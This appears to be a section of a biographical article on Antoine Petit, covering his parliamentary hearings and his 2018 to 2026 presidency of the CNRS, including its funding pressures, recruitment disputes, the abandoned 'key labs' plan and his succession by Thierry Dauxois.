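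At the hearing of 16 January 2018, while still head of Inria, Petit named AI, along with climate change, vaccines and personalised medicine, as a subject on which scientists should inform politicians and the public. Asked about false news, he warned that any image or recording could be falsified and any nonsense attributed to anyone. He said Inria had the skills to trace false stories to their origin, although this took some time.

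He put more weight on education than on detection. He called it "dramatic" that French teenagers received no real education in digital technology, and thought this explained why decision-makers, especially politicians, sometimes had gaps in the subject. He had already served on the working group that drafted the syllabus for an optional computing course in French lycées, planned for 2009, and in 2013 had co-written a report for two European computing associations, *Informatics education: Europe cannot afford to miss the boat*.

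## President of the CNRS, 2018 to 2026

When Petit appeared before the deputies on 16 January 2018, the CNRS had been without a permanent head for almost three months. Alain Fuchs had led it for eight years, and Anne Peyroche, a geneticist, had been interim president since 24 October 2017. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L’ex-présidente par intérim du CNRS doit s’expliquer sur ses travaux scientifiques*, the atomic energy commission (CEA), where she had worked, summoned her to explain possible anomalies in papers she had published between 2001 and 2012. The CNRS said only that she was "empêchée" (unable to carry out her duties). After both parliamentary committees voted, the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, made Petit interim president on 18 January. He became permanent president on 24 January, according to Science Forum South Africa's *Professor Antoine Petit* (2025).

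His first term ended on 24 January 2022. The committees heard him again on 2 February, and his reappointment came a week later, on 9 February. Maxime Minot, a deputy from the conservative party Les Républicains, objected to the timing. With a presidential election coming, he thought Macron should have kept Petit on as interim head until the vote was over. The Assemblée nationale, Sénat (2018) and Sénat (2022) records give these results:

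| Committee | Took part | Votes cast | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Assembly, 2018 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Senate, 2018 | 25 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| National Assembly, 2022 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 2 |
| Senate, 2022 | 30 | 28 | 28 | 0 |

Nobody voted against Petit in 2018, although nine of the 25 senators who took part did not cast a valid vote. In 2022, two of the 51 votes were against him, short of the 31 needed to block him.

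### Basic research in the service of society

In 2018 Petit presented six priorities:

1. world-class basic research in every field
2. work across disciplines, especially on problems facing society
3. breakthrough innovation with companies
4. a stronger French presence in international research
5. new partnerships with the universities, which had become autonomous
6. scientific advice for decision-makers and the public

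Petit wanted the CNRS to act as one national body and thought its institutes worked too much in isolation. He said that the CNRS, with researchers in almost every field, should be the champion of interdisciplinary research but was not quite there. He proposed bringing together people from different joint research units for a limited time, without asking biologists to move into a mathematics laboratory or mathematicians into a biology one. He also wanted the CNRS to coordinate French efforts, which he openly called "lobbying", to influence the European Commission's calls for proposals while they were being drafted.

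Petit summed up the programme for his second term as "basic research serving society". Yannick Kerlogot, a deputy, told him that the press was contrasting him with another candidate who cared more about exploratory research. Petit replied that industrial problems were a source of basic questions. Finding materials that dampen noise is incremental work, for instance, but turning the absorbed noise into energy is a problem for basic research. He added that a researcher would not follow him if he prescribed a subject.

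The Covid-19 pandemic had also changed how he saw the CNRS's role in public debate. Some of its researchers had gone on television to discuss matters outside their field, and viewers gave their words extra weight because of the institution's name. The CNRS therefore set up a scientific expertise unit to state what researchers knew, what they did not know and what they were assuming, and to leave recommendations to others. Pierre Henriet, a deputy, complained that activism was damaging the rigour of many CNRS laboratories, particularly in the humanities and social sciences. Petit answered that researchers may speak as citizens but must not pass off their opinions as science, and he admitted that the line is hard to draw. He answered "no" when the senator Yan Chantrel, who raised the minister's request for a CNRS inquiry to separate academic research from activism, asked whether he believed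 in policing researchers.

Artificial intelligence was one of six societal challenges in the CNRS's contract with the state for 2019 to 2023, alongside global warming, the energy transition, health and the environment, the "territories of the future" and educational inequality. At the 2022 hearings, Petit mentioned AI mainly as an example of how long research takes to prove useful. He told the senators that deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons, was based on discoveries made thirty years earlier. He told the deputies that nobody fifty years ago could have known all the consequences of AI.

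On 17 January 2018, the day before he took over at the CNRS, Petit spoke to a Sénat committee about the politics of algorithms. France was replacing APB, the program that assigned school-leavers to university courses, with a platform called Parcoursup. Petit said APB had been neither fair nor unfair, because it only carried out political choices, and that AI raised the same question, since an algorithm does what people tell it to do. He wanted the criteria debated first and the algorithm made transparent, but warned that the published code would be too technical for most people to learn much from it. His argument that algorithms only follow instructions is more convincing for an admissions program, whose rules people write, than for systems that learn their rules from data.

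### Companies, patents and start-ups

In November 2021 the CNRS celebrated its 200th active joint laboratory with a company. The partners in such a laboratory choose the subjects together, and the CNRS still does basic research there. Petit also told the deputies in 2022 that the CNRS and its university partners created nearly a hundred start-ups a year. He wanted a "start-up studio" to pick the most promising ones, and more money for testing early-stage ideas, although he accepted that many of these would lead nowhere. He proposed that the state help fund the joint laboratories alongside the CNRS and the company. He said European rules would allow this as long as the subsidy went to the laboratory and not to the company.

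Senator Sylvie Robert asked what the public got back, for example from patents and licences. Petit replied that the CNRS filed more patents jointly with companies than anyone else, but that the company usually paid for them because the CNRS could not afford to defend them. He added that no large university earned much from its licences either, and that the return came indirectly, through jobs and the taxes of companies that won new markets. In 2018 he had already told senators that the right measure was the wealth created for the country, not the CNRS's own revenue.

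That standard is reasonable, but his figures for 2022 do not meet it because they count laboratories and companies. The auditors at Inria had already objected that the number of start-ups shows little about their economic value. The CNRS's record on European funding was also mixed. Michelet, the deputy who reported on Dauxois's nomination in 2026, cited findings by the Cour des comptes from March 2025. In the part of Horizon Europe for basic research, 20% of the CNRS's applications succeeded, and it won more contracts than any other French institution. It did much worse in the part for applied research, which has twice the money, and the court blamed weak partnerships between public bodies and companies.

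Dauxois nonetheless called Petit's innovation policy a great success and promised to strengthen it. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, warned that pressure to create start-ups could threaten scientific autonomy. Dauxois answered that not every researcher had to innovate and that he had never done so himself.

### Fewer posts, then less cash

Most of the CNRS's money comes from the state subsidy, a yearly grant for salaries and running costs. In the Assemblée nationale hearing of 2022, Petit put the subsidy at more than €2.7 billion in 2021, including €2.3 billion for salaries. The share spent on salaries had risen from 80% in 2010 to over 84%, even though the CNRS had lost nearly 11% of the staff paid from the subsidy, or about 3,000 posts. On these figures, the average post took up a share of the subsidy about 18% larger than in 2010. Petit complained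 that the CNRS had less left for research, when cutting staff ought to have left it with more.

The CNRS's own income had grown by more than 10% over the same period. Petit took this as a sign of the staff's energy, but Muriel Ressiguier, a deputy from La France insoumise, saw a shift from permanent posts to temporary ones. She counted 1,579 civil-service posts lost between 2007 and 2019, while jobs outside the state's staffing limit rose by 995 in a single year.

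Petit asked for a contract that would fix the CNRS's resources for several years. The existing contract included objectives and performance measures but no funding commitment. He also wanted to give each new researcher €200,000 to start a group. This would cost €50 million a year for 250 recruits, about 2% of the subsidy. A deputy, Pascale Cesar, put the average starting funding in 2020 at €10,000. Petit said researchers could earn one and a half times or twice as much in Switzerland or Germany, and that the consequences of losing them would appear only five or ten years later.

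Women at the CNRS also earned 17% less than men on average, according to Ressiguier. Dauxois later credited Petit with changing how the CNRS judges its promotions. It now looks at the proportion of women among everyone eligible, not just among applicants, because women are less likely to apply.

In 2023, during Petit's second term, Hcéres found that the CNRS's strategic direction lacked clarity and linked this to the board of directors' limited involvement. It also called for a "commando operation" to cut bureaucracy. The Cour des comptes described the CNRS's finances as flourishing, with €1.4 billion in cash at the end of 2023. But on 3 June 2026 Dauxois told the Assemblée nationale committee that the CNRS's unallocated cash had disappeared in 24 months and that its financial future was in danger.

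Both statements can be true, because the CNRS cannot freely spend all the cash it holds. Dauxois said its researchers had won about €1 billion from Europe and the ANR, all of it tied to particular projects. He said another €500 million, from the part of grants that covers general costs, had disappeared as part of the national effort to reduce spending. Saint-Martin gave the same figure for compulsory expenses that the state had not reimbursed over two years. He added that Petit had protested at the last moment against a further cut of €20 million in the 2026 budget.

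So the loss seems to have come mainly from government decisions and is weak evidence of mismanagement by Petit. Dauxois spoke of a crisis in the system around the CNRS. He ruled out a hiring freeze, which would save only about €40 million a year in salaries, because it would soon force laboratories to close.

### Helping the very good become better

Because money was scarce, Petit wanted the CNRS to be selective. He told the deputies in 2022 that its role was to help very good researchers become even better, as a team might help athletes who had already qualified for the Olympics to win a medal. Others could help good researchers become very good. He thought the CNRS should concentrate on work where being a national body made a difference. As evidence of its quality, he cited its European Research Council grants. CNRS employees had won more than half of those held in France, although they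 made up only about 11% of the country's academic researchers.

He had made the same argument in 2018, when a deputy from Normandy asked why the region had so few permanent CNRS staff. Petit replied that there could be excellence anywhere, but that the CNRS should support only excellence and that regional development was not its job.

This policy depends on recognising the best early enough, and Petit's own examples show how difficult that is. He told senators that scientists had discovered messenger RNA in 1961, decades before it was used in vaccines, and he made the same point about deep learning. Dauxois, by contrast, wanted the CNRS to choose priorities but keep a very wide range of subjects. He pointed to quantum physics, where today's start-ups build on work that Michel Devoret and Alain Aspect did forty years ago.

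Control over CNRS recruitment was already in dispute when Petit arrived. Recruitment has two stages. A committee of specialists, some elected by their peers, ranks the candidates, and then a second jury, whose members the management proposes, makes the final selection. Sabine Rubin, a deputy, complained that in 2017 the second juries had overturned an unusual number of rankings, and that the section for sociology and law had ended up with no sociologist. Petit objected that she made the second jury sound like a panel of house painters when its members were scientists too. He agreed that it should not redo the first jury's work. But his experience at Inria led him to think that juries could sort candidates into groups more reliably than they could rank them individually, so the specialists might form the groups and the second jury could choose within them according to scientific policy. This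 would have given the management more influence over who was hired.

In 2019 Petit argued for selection far more provocatively, calling for an unequal and "Darwinian" law on research spending for 2021 to 2030. The government was preparing the law, and he served on the working group on competitive funding and laboratory budgets. In 2026 Saint-Martin was still blaming low morale in the laboratories on the former president's "Darwinian" view of science and the competition he had introduced.

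In 2022, Ressiguier had objected more broadly that the law Parliament passed in late 2020 pushed French research further towards an "Anglo-Saxon" model, with more calls for projects, less regular funding and fewer civil servants. Petit replied that competition for researchers was a fact France had to take into account, without giving up civil-service status at the CNRS. He also thought the ANR should fund 30 to 35% of the projects it receives, because below that level the system becomes a lottery and researchers spend too much time on applications. He distrusted numerical indicators and preferred the judgment of other scientists. His position was more moderate than his slogan, but he never suggested that the CNRS should spread its money evenly.

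### Key labs and the universities

In December 2024, Petit launched a plan for "key labs", which applied this approach to whole laboratories. The CNRS would choose a minority of them for priority support. Dauxois, who was on its management committee, put the share at 20%, or about 200 of its roughly 1,000 units.

In a letter to staff on 30 January 2025, Petit (2025) argued that a state body needed a firm scientific policy, especially when money was short. He wrote that the CNRS alone was responsible for choosing its priorities and how to carry them out. The argument is strong when applied to the CNRS's own money, but most of its laboratories are shared, and a ranking by one partner affects the staff and reputation of the others.

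The plan also met resistance inside the CNRS. In February 2026 its Conseil scientifique recommended dropping it in *Enquête du Conseil scientifique auprès des directrices et directeurs d’unités* (2026), which drew on a survey of unit directors. The council considered the key labs too centralising and wanted fair and transparent schemes developed through consultation. By June the management had abandoned the plan. Dauxois told the deputies that it had done so after long discussion, and that selecting 20% of laboratories in this way had not been a good decision for French research. He rejected a deputy's description of the plan as neoliberal, however, and said the CNRS had to encourage its most brilliant researchers while supporting others who might be the most brilliant tomorrow.

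University staff were also angry that the CNRS was withdrawing altogether from some laboratories. Le Snesup (2026), the magazine of a higher-education union, called this "désUMRisation", from UMR, the French abbreviation for a joint research unit. It accused the CNRS of acting brutally, secretively and without respect for procedure, and of undoing a partnership with the universities that had worked since the 1960s.

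Petit had explained his thinking on joint units well before this dispute. In 2018 he said that some had five or six parent institutions, which made them complicated to run. In 2022 he told deputies that he did not want to abolish the joint unit, but that it should no longer be the only way of working together. The CNRS and a university could also cooperate on a single team, or on something larger such as an observatory. He told senators that the CNRS should more often be a secondary partner, involved only in a particular facility or field. Hcéres had also recommended fewer units. Arguments for fewer units do not answer the union's complaint about procedure.

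Dauxois praised Petit's charisma and his record on innovation and international work, but said his relations with the universities had sometimes been difficult. He hoped a change of president would help, and promised that the CNRS would honour its five-year commitments to laboratories until they expired.

### After 8 February 2026

Petit's second term ended before the state had chosen a successor. Michelet described the presidency as vacant from 8 February, but Petit may have stayed on as interim head. The February bulletin of the CNRS (2026) lists a decision of 9 February renewing the powers of deputy heads, institute directors and regional delegates to sign on the president's behalf, which would fit an interim appointment starting that day. The agenda for the Conseil scientifique du CNRS's *Réunion plénière des 9 et 10 février 2026* (2026) lists Petit as chairman and CEO for a discussion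 on 10 February, but it was drawn up on 6 February, before the reported vacancy. Neither document is an appointment order, so it is uncertain who formally ran the CNRS in the four months after his term ended.

Thierry Dauxois was appointed to succeed Petit on 10 June 2026. That day the research minister, Philippe Baptiste, thanked Petit for leading the CNRS for eight years, in a statement carried in AeroMorning's *Thierry Dauxois appointed President of the CNRS* (2026). *Une année avec le CNRS* (Lerolle, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), the annual report with a legal deposit date of July 2026, still lists Petit as publication director.
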